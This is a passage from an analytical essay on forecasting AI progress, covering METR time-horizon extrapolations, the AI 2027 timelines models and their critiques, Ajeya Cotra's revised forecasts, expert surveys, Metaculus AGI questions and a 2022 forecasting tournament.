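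Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and argues that his gaps are much larger. But his argument depends on the classifier's estimates being roughly right, and OpenAI's September report describes them only as the time "a human would take". If the classifier estimated the time for an outsider, the correction for familiarity would not apply and the gap would be about as large as Naam says. OpenAI could settle much of this by timing some of its own researchers and some newcomers on a sample of the tasks.

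Real requests can also be vague or impossible, and agents can fail because their tools break. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 15% are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the rest, and if more than 20% are, it can't reach 80%.

An agent might have an 80% horizon of one hour if every request were possible. On METR's curve with a typical steepness, 10% impossible requests would cut its measured horizon to about 27 minutes, and 15% would cut it to 12. Naam has adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools, but apparently not the Google one. Such corrections can't be very precise, because a few percentage points make this much difference.

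Impossible requests can't explain the whole gap. If 15% of requests were impossible, a measured 50% horizon would fall by only about a third, but METR's newest 50% horizons are also nearly twenty times as long as the roughly two hours implied by OpenAI's October rates.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. This is the weakest part of his case. Researchers who trust a better model may give it vaguer and harder requests, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the model improves. Grouping tasks by length doesn't correct for this, since a badly specified three-hour task and a well-specified one go in the same group. Four months is also a short time to measure a trend that depends so heavily on small changes in the failure rate.

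Naam's figures are still useful to someone deciding what to leave to an agent. When a researcher at one of these companies gives an agent a typical request and won't check the result, the agent seems to reach 80% success only on tasks measured in minutes. This holds whether failures come from the model or from the way people ask. But the figures don't show that the models are over thirty times less capable than METR's tests suggest. Naam has no comparable figures for Anthropic, and he criticises the company for not releasing them.

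### More code, fewer extra releases

Completing more tasks does not necessarily lead to many more finished products. In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Much of the extra code may simply have been bad or unnecessary. But the same result could occur if all of it were good, because programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and agree on changes. If writing code takes up a share *s* of the work on a release and AI makes it *k* times as fast, then

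releases per month, relative to before = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

A 180% increase means *k* is 2.8. With *s* at 36%, the formula gives 1.3, or 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. Real releases vary in size, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a large gain in one part of a job can lead to a much smaller gain in the total.

The flat downloads are harder to interpret. They could mean that the extra releases were not very useful. But people have limited time to try new software, so downloads might have stayed flat even if the releases were as good as before.

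A similar comparison is possible for AI research, where the finished product is a better model. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, while Epoch AI's public version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. This difference is small and may not be real, because OpenAI's models do better on the internal version than on the public one.

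Agents can work many more hours without a matching gain in progress, partly because people still do much of the work that decides whether a model improves. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI also expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main limit on progress.

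It is too early to conclude that the agents have made little difference to OpenAI's models. Use of the agents grew mostly after May, and much of that work will only show up in later models. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which suggests that the effect can be large, although outsiders can't check most of the evidence for that estimate.

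## Forecasts made by extending trends

Every measure so far describes models that already exist. To predict when assistants will be able to do work that takes a person a month, a forecaster can fit a line to one of these measures and extend it. People disagree mostly about how much past data to fit and whether the line will stay straight.

### GPT-4's coding score, predicted in advance

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems. The prediction came from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and used a power law:

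−(average of ln *p*) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

Here *p* is a model's chance of solving a problem, *C* is the computing used to train it, and *α* and *k* are constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. The left side is zero if the model always succeeds, and it grows as success becomes rarer. Each tenfold increase in computing shrinks the left side by the same factor.

Suppose *k* is 0.2 and a small model typically succeeds 13.5% of the time, which makes the left side 2. Using 1,000 times as much computing multiplies the left side by 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25. This lowers it to about 0.5, which corresponds to a typical success rate of about 60%.

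OpenAI's predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group of problems and almost as accurate for the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method only works for problems that every small model can solve at least occasionally, so it can't predict abilities that small models lack. It also doesn't predict when a model will reach a given score. OpenAI knew how much computing power GPT-4 would use and trained models of every size with the same methods, but an outsider in 2023 didn't know how much computing power later models would use or that reasoning training was coming.

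### A model in 2030, as seen from 2023

In June 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a broader forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He looked at how quickly models had been improving and extended those rates to 2030, allowing for things that might slow them down or speed them up. He thought the common method, taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, underestimates progress in a fast-moving field.

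Steinhardt expected a 2030 model to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and to work about five times as fast as a person. He estimated the size of the workforce it could provide from the computing used to train it. The computing that trained GPT-3 could instead have run the model for about 900 billion tokens. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 266 million tokens a year, so 900 billion tokens is about 3,400 years of human thought. Training sets keep growing, and he put the figure for 2030 at 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months.

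He was more cautious about autonomy. He guessed, very roughly, that the model could run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. In machine-learning research, he thought it would run experiments and write them up, while people chose the direction and judged the results.

Much of this arrived early. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the UK's hardest simulated network in every attempt. The division of labour in research that Steinhardt forecast is also close to what Epoch found when it gave models tasks from its own staff's work. The forecast was a deliberate attempt not to be surprised, but it still seems to have been several years too slow on some points.

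### One extrapolation in full

METR's time horizon is the easiest trend to turn into a date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about one hour. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

ln 167 / ln 2 = 7.4

The date is then 24 February 2025 plus 7.4 times the doubling time. The last column of the table gives the horizon that the same lines predict for 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest update.

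| Doubling time | Models it comes from | One-month horizon | Predicted for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | May 2029 | 8 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | October 2027 | 29 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | December 2026 | 140 hours |

All three lines start from the same model and end at the same target, but the choice of period moves the date by almost two and a half years. The starting horizon matters far less. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon had been half an hour, the slowest line would reach the target seven months later and the fastest three months later. The starting value would have to be wrong by a factor of about 18 to move the slowest line's date as much as the choice of period does.

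METR's update reportedly put the best models close to a 40-hour working week. That is between the two faster lines and about five times the forecast from the slowest one, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed since. The slope also calls for caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds a kink between 2 and 30 minutes in how human time relates to difficulty for AI, which could distort the trend as models pass through that range.

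A one-month horizon is only about two doublings from 40 hours. Models would reach it in July 2027 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or in January 2028 at a doubling time of 207 days. The choice of period now matters much less for this target, but it is still the main factor in forecasts of a more distant one. Models would reach a horizon of a working year, 2,000 hours, in mid-2028 at the faster pace and in early 2030 at the slower one.

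### METR's own projection

Kwa and colleagues also used a 167-hour month in 2025. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as they do. Their central estimate for when AI would reach that horizon was mid-2029. Their 80% range was mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion, but mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031.

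They also extended the 2024–2025 trend alone, which put about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this forecast because it used only seven frontier models. Their caution was reasonable at the time, but progress has since been closer to the 2024–2025 trend than to the slower one they preferred.

The ranges look narrow for a forecast four years ahead because they cover only noise in the data and choices in the analysis. Kwa and colleagues said most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it would hold for real work. Naam's comparison with real use suggests that the same milestone could come much later in an ordinary research job.

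*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, extends the trends in METR's 50% and 80% time horizons to estimate when they will reach a day, a week, a month and a year of work. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, where METR considers its old tasks unreliable. This is sensible, but it removes the models that would best show whether the pace has changed. The study calls its dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast of when AI will replace products. It also fits the trend to older models only and checks the result against newer ones, a useful test that few such forecasts include.

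### How the AI 2027 forecast works

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027. It reached a very large audience, partly because it came with forecasting models. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many agents of this system as it has research engineers, and each agent would work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

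Their simpler method extends METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They set the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. He thought six months on real tasks would correspond to about ten years on METR's.

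The most important choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's odds were 50%, 40% and 10%. Both thought a speed-up was plausible because going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day projects. The recent fall in METR's doubling time also suggested a speed-up, though it was based on little data.

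If each doubling takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's is about 16.3. Their central values alone give the following waiting times from March 2025.

| Curve | Month and a half needed | Ten years needed | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
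| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months if the doubling time stays constant but only eight if it shrinks.

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and allowed for companies having better models internally than in public. Finally, they accounted for AI speeding up AI research. If AI makes progress 1.87 times as fast, a year's worth of progress takes a little over six months, and the resulting models speed up progress further. Even the "constant" curve therefore bends upwards once this feedback begins.

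The feedback calculation had a mistake. In one example, the code produced a multiplier of 3.06 when it should have been 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the mistake in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved their median date by about nine months.

Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 with the simpler method, though Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039. Their other method starts from the date when AI models are expected to reach the maximum score on METR's machine-learning research tasks, then adds time for each ability still missing, such as handling very large codebases or working without feedback. It gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After considering everything outside the two methods, Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028, while three professional forecasters estimated 2033.

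Critics found it odd that the AI 2027 scenario was named after a year its own forecasters thought too early. A reply in *Comments on AI 2027* explains that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for each of them, even though their medians were later. A superhuman coder could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it, and this long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely year.

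### titotal's objection to the curve

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, went through the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and objected most strongly to the shrinking doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028 on the central values. Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon needed affects that date, so even an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach a horizon of a trillion years by then.

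A Reddit user tried something similar with the full simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also includes slower curves.

titotal also pointed out that Lifland and Jurkovic had treated the 10% as certain, although few numbers in the simulation matter more. Many other curves also grow faster than an exponential, and a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this one in particular. As for the claim that longer tasks get easier to extend, titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones.

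Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and awarded titotal $500. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that they should ideally have included uncertainty about it. But they still thought some acceleration was plausible, especially at long horizons, and considered their model the least bad one available. Lifland put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10% even without built-in acceleration, and at roughly 25% to 40% in his updated models, which included it.

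The AI Futures Project has a more general argument for this type of curve. If an AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, and an exponential never does. A reader replied that the horizon only needs to exceed what one person could do in a lifetime, which an exponential can reach. Superhuman ability indeed doesn't require an infinite horizon. The argument is still a fair reason to doubt that the doubling time will stay constant indefinitely, but it doesn't show whether the change will come at a horizon of a week, a year or a century.

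In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a better reason to expect acceleration. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller pieces. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some planning and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

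It is not yet clear whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Lifland and Jurkovic's central values, before adding any feedback from AI research, give an 80% horizon in late November 2026 of about 6 hours if the doubling time is constant and 14 hours if it shrinks. METR's 50% horizon of about 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 8 hours if the 80% horizon is five times shorter, as it typically was in early 2025, or 4 hours if it is ten times shorter, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6. Both are closer to the forecast with a constant doubling time, but this is weak evidence because the tasks are new and the 80% values are so uncertain.

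### Revised dates and a grade for the scenario

Changes to Lifland's models in May 2025 moved their median dates later, to 2029 and 2030 for the two methods. At the end of the year, the group replaced these models with a new one that used a new milestone, the automated coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The superhuman coder milestone instead required 30-fold speed and numbers, so dates for the two can't be treated as one series.

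In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, so some of the revision may reflect a new measuring tool rather than faster progress. The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly again in August, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident in them.

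*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. This conversion is rough because the scenario's pace isn't constant.

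The 65% is an average of very different results. Company revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. The grade for how much AI speeds up programmers was very low, which the AI Futures Project attributes to a starting estimate that was too high. It had published *AI 2027* before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The group later estimated that AI helped programmers about as much in late 2025 as it had originally thought AI did in early 2025. The low grade therefore reduces the average but doesn't show that progress during the year was slow.

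The grade covers 2025 only. The scenario appears to have overestimated the pace of progress in its first year, but to have been much more accurate than a forecast of little change would have been. Its most dramatic claims are about 2027 and can't be graded yet.

### Cotra's forecast and its replacement

Cotra made a more modest prediction on 14 January 2026. The best model on METR's chart was then Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

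Seven weeks later, she withdrew the forecast as much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. This impressed her more than METR's noisy estimate of 12 hours for the model, which she didn't take literally. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

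METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only a little over 50 hours by the end of December. She was right that her January forecast was too low, but her March guess now looks too high.

Her mistake in March was probably about the starting point, not the pace. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 74 hours by late November and close to 100 by the end of the year. Either Opus 4.6's true horizon was shorter than 12 hours or METR's new tasks are harder for models than the old ones. In either case, a single noisy measurement had a large effect on a forecast for the same year.

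Cotra also revisited her other January predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), five months before they were due. She had predicted that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a wave of news about AI proving obscure theorems, she concluded that she had been wrong, but on closer inspection she found the case more ambiguous. A numerical forecast avoids this problem if people still trust the measuring tool when the date arrives.

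### Slowing down or speeding up

Early in 2026, some forecasters expected the horizon to go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027. They thought the recent speed-up came largely from reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 50% of training computing, it grows fifty-fold without any increase in the total. After that, its share can at most double, so it has to grow roughly as fast as the total.

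Total computing has been growing by a factor of three or four each year. A fifty-fold increase equals about three years of growth at that rate, so losing this source of growth would matter a good deal. Growth in the total may also slow, because by around 2030 another few years at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had similar concerns about computing, though they expected better algorithms to make up for part of a slowdown. They also said that training models to act as agents may have given a one-time boost.

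METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a return to seven months. But a trend fitted to several years of models responds slowly to a change in the newest ones, and 2027 hasn't arrived yet. The argument about computing budgets doesn't depend on the exact date. Companies can't spend more than 100% of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, so anyone who extends the recent trend far beyond 2027 has to assume some other source of growth.

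The most obvious candidate is AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is the best evidence so far for the feedback in Lifland and Jurkovic's model, though it covers only one company. The feedback could weaken if experiments need more computing than companies can afford, since faster researchers would then spend more time waiting for results.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the 50% horizon is already growing faster than exponentially. On software engineering (SWE) tasks with a clear specification, an agent can write tests, try something, see what fails and keep going. Several agents can write separate sets of tests to catch one another's errors. A bad decision then wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, so a longer task is not necessarily much harder than a shorter one.

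This only works where the agent can tell that something has gone wrong. Redwood Research finds that on many other tasks, agents still make poor judgements and often fail to notice their mistakes. The horizon could therefore rise quickly for well-specified programming but much more slowly for research planning or client work. If so, the date when models reach a "one-month horizon" will depend on what kind of work the forecaster has in mind.

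## Forecasts from surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms

Extending a trend requires deciding which trend matters. Another approach is to ask many people for a date and let each weigh test scores against whatever else they know. The most recent central estimates for when some kind of human-level AI will arrive run from 2028 to 2098. Much of that 70-year range comes from differences in the questions, though people also disagree about the pace of progress.

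### How each method arrives at a date

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In the first round, in 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers it contacted replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 it expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, according to its *FAQ*. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 respondents left after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

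Half of the respondents estimate the chance that something will be possible within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance by 2050 at 10%, 60% and 80%, the average is 50% and the reported year is 2050, even though two of the three expected it sooner.

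Averaging the years themselves wouldn't work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In the raw 2023 answers shown in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median time until an even chance that machines could do every occupation was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys a smaller group. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, and members of the public for comparison. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and FRI reports the median for each group. In an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, FRI also had participants try to persuade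 each other.

Experts disagree a lot, which the median forecasts don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people assign probabilities to a range of dates and can revise them as often as they like. They earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their predictions into one community estimate. A survey records what people thought in one month, whereas the Metaculus estimate can change within days of a new model's release. But people can join or leave at any time, so a shift in the estimate may come from a change in who is forecasting as well as from forecasters changing their minds.

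### What has to happen

AI Impacts asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", including physical tasks. It asks separately about "full automation of labour", when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions require only that such machines be possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) quotes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore aspects of jobs that require being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

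The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Panelists don't forecast the arrival of this system directly. They estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that it exists, and then the year in which they expect this if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Because those years assume that AGI arrives this century, 2050 is a little too early as an overall even-odds date. Half of all the probability is 62.5% of the 80%, which falls about midway between 2050 and 2065,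 so the overall date would be around 2057. (This treats the group's median answers as if they came from one person.)

FRI also asked about agreement in an earlier wave, when it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticised this because the share of people who will choose a scenario is different from the chance that it happens. A panelist who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and that everyone would recognise it, should expect either nearly all of the panel to choose it or nearly none. FRI revised its report, as a comment below its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability, though a panel could still take years to agree that AGI had arrived.

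Metaculus uses much more concrete criteria. An early version of the "weakly general" question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do all of the following:

- pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people;
- score at least 90% on questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to;
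- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", meaning it could, for example, explain its SAT answers or describe what it is doing in the game. Either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developer can settle the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

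The "first general" question is harder. Its copy on a prediction market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour conversation test with text, images and audio, in which judges deliberately ask difficult questions. The original also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so a language model without a robot can't qualify.

The table lists these definitions with the latest dates. The Metaculus dates are from its list of AGI questions in late July 2026. The table also includes two surveys of other groups, one by AI Digest, an online publication about AI progress, and one by the news site Cybernews.

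| Question | What has to happen | Asked | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2098 |
| AI Digest, high-level machine intelligence | Same as AI Impacts | November 2024 to January 2025 | 2030 |
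| FRI panel, AGI | Most panelists agree that an affordable system beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | April to May 2026 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes four tests: conversation, pronouns, school mathematics and a video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | One system passes harder tests, including a long conversation and robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
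| Cybernews, AGI | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | October 2026 | Three to five years away |

A system could meet Metaculus's "weakly general" criteria and still be unable to do most people's jobs. So a Metaculus user who expects such a system in 2028 and a researcher who expects high-level machine intelligence in 2042 may not disagree.

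The Cybernews survey shows how much a looser definition of AGI can change the answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Hardly anyone could say that AGI as FRI defines it already exists. More than half of the researchers also thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because there were so few respondents and there is no account of how Cybernews chose them.

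AI Digest and AI Impacts used the same definition at almost the same time and still got dates 12 years apart, so most of the gap must come from who answered. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior people in AI who expected fast progress, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that it would end extremely badly. AI Impacts contacted authors whether or not they were interested in forecasting, which makes its sample more representative of researchers but not necessarily better at forecasting.

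### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts survey's date for full automation of labour is 56 years later than its date for high-level machine intelligence. This order is odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they can presumably do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

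AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but the earlier questions probably contribute. Before respondents estimate when full automation will happen, they estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of ordinary ones.

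Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. In the 2023 round, those asked for years gave a median of 20 years for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. Those asked for probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. For occupations, respondents asked for years gave a median of 70 years, while those asked for probabilities put the chance at 10% within 50 years.

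To get a single result, Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, using the median probability for each year instead of the mean. For the 2023 round, this gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published date for high-level machine intelligence from the same round was 2047, and he found that people reported it far more often than the date for occupations.

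He had very little confidence that the median was a better choice than the mean, so there is little reason to prefer 2073 to 2047 or the reverse. His advice to report a range seems sound, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities for 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions since 2016, so its surveys form the longest series. The first date for full automation, 2138, is 2016 plus the 122 years given in that year's survey.

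| Asked | High-level machine intelligence | Years away | Full automation of labour | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the six years before GPT-4, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only two years earlier, and the date for full automation moved later. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) described the first forecast as eight years shorter, which is true of the waiting time, but six of those years had passed between surveys. The large change came between 2022 and October 2023, the period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts also expanded its sample in that period, so part of the change may come from asking different people. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since both dates moved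 a long way in the same direction and moved again in the next survey.

The latest answers are from December 2024, when OpenAI had just released the full version of o1, so they can't reflect what researchers have learned from the models of 2025 and 2026.

FRI's more recent panel twice rated AI's likely importance to society in 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. The change was modest for nine months in which test scores rose quickly, though a technology's importance to society depends on much more than test scores.

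The Metaculus date for weakly general AI has instead moved later. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, records an early community estimate of 18 October 2025. By February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed 21 October 2027. The estimate moved up to 19 April 2027 in August 2025, back to October 2027 that October, and out to 23 August 2028 by July 2026. GPT-5 and its successors repeatedly set new records during that time.

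Some of this delay would happen even if no forecaster changed their mind. In August 2025, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Once January had passed without such a system, the first 25% was ruled out. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5% (25% plus 37.5%). That date is about midway between April 2027 and June 2030, or late 2028.

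The actual estimate in July 2026 was slightly earlier than that. The passage of time alone could therefore account for the whole move since August 2025, and the forecasters who remained may even have become a little more optimistic. When a forecast gives an event a good chance of happening soon, its median moves later as time passes without the event, so a later median is weak evidence that people think progress has slowed.

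The criteria are probably the other reason. The leading models would very likely pass the pronoun and SAT tests, but being able to explore every room in *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't help a company sell subscriptions to its assistant. One trader on the play-money market bet against an early date because of that game and the rule that the system must be unified. A model can gain 15 points on the ECI without bringing the question closer to resolution, unless someone also runs the required tests.

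The date for the first general system has barely changed. It was 31 July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and October 2032 by July 2026. If anything, this is the more encouraging of the two Metaculus series for someone who expects fast progress, because the date slipped by only about three months over 17 months.

### The 2022 tournament

None of these AGI dates can be checked yet, but the same groups have answered many short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* measures the errors on AI by the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long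 texts.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score models reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score models reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score models reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The superforecasters did worse every time, giving these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. The four outcomes have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all of them. Still, it is a serious mistake to give a 2.3% probability to something that happens less than three years later.

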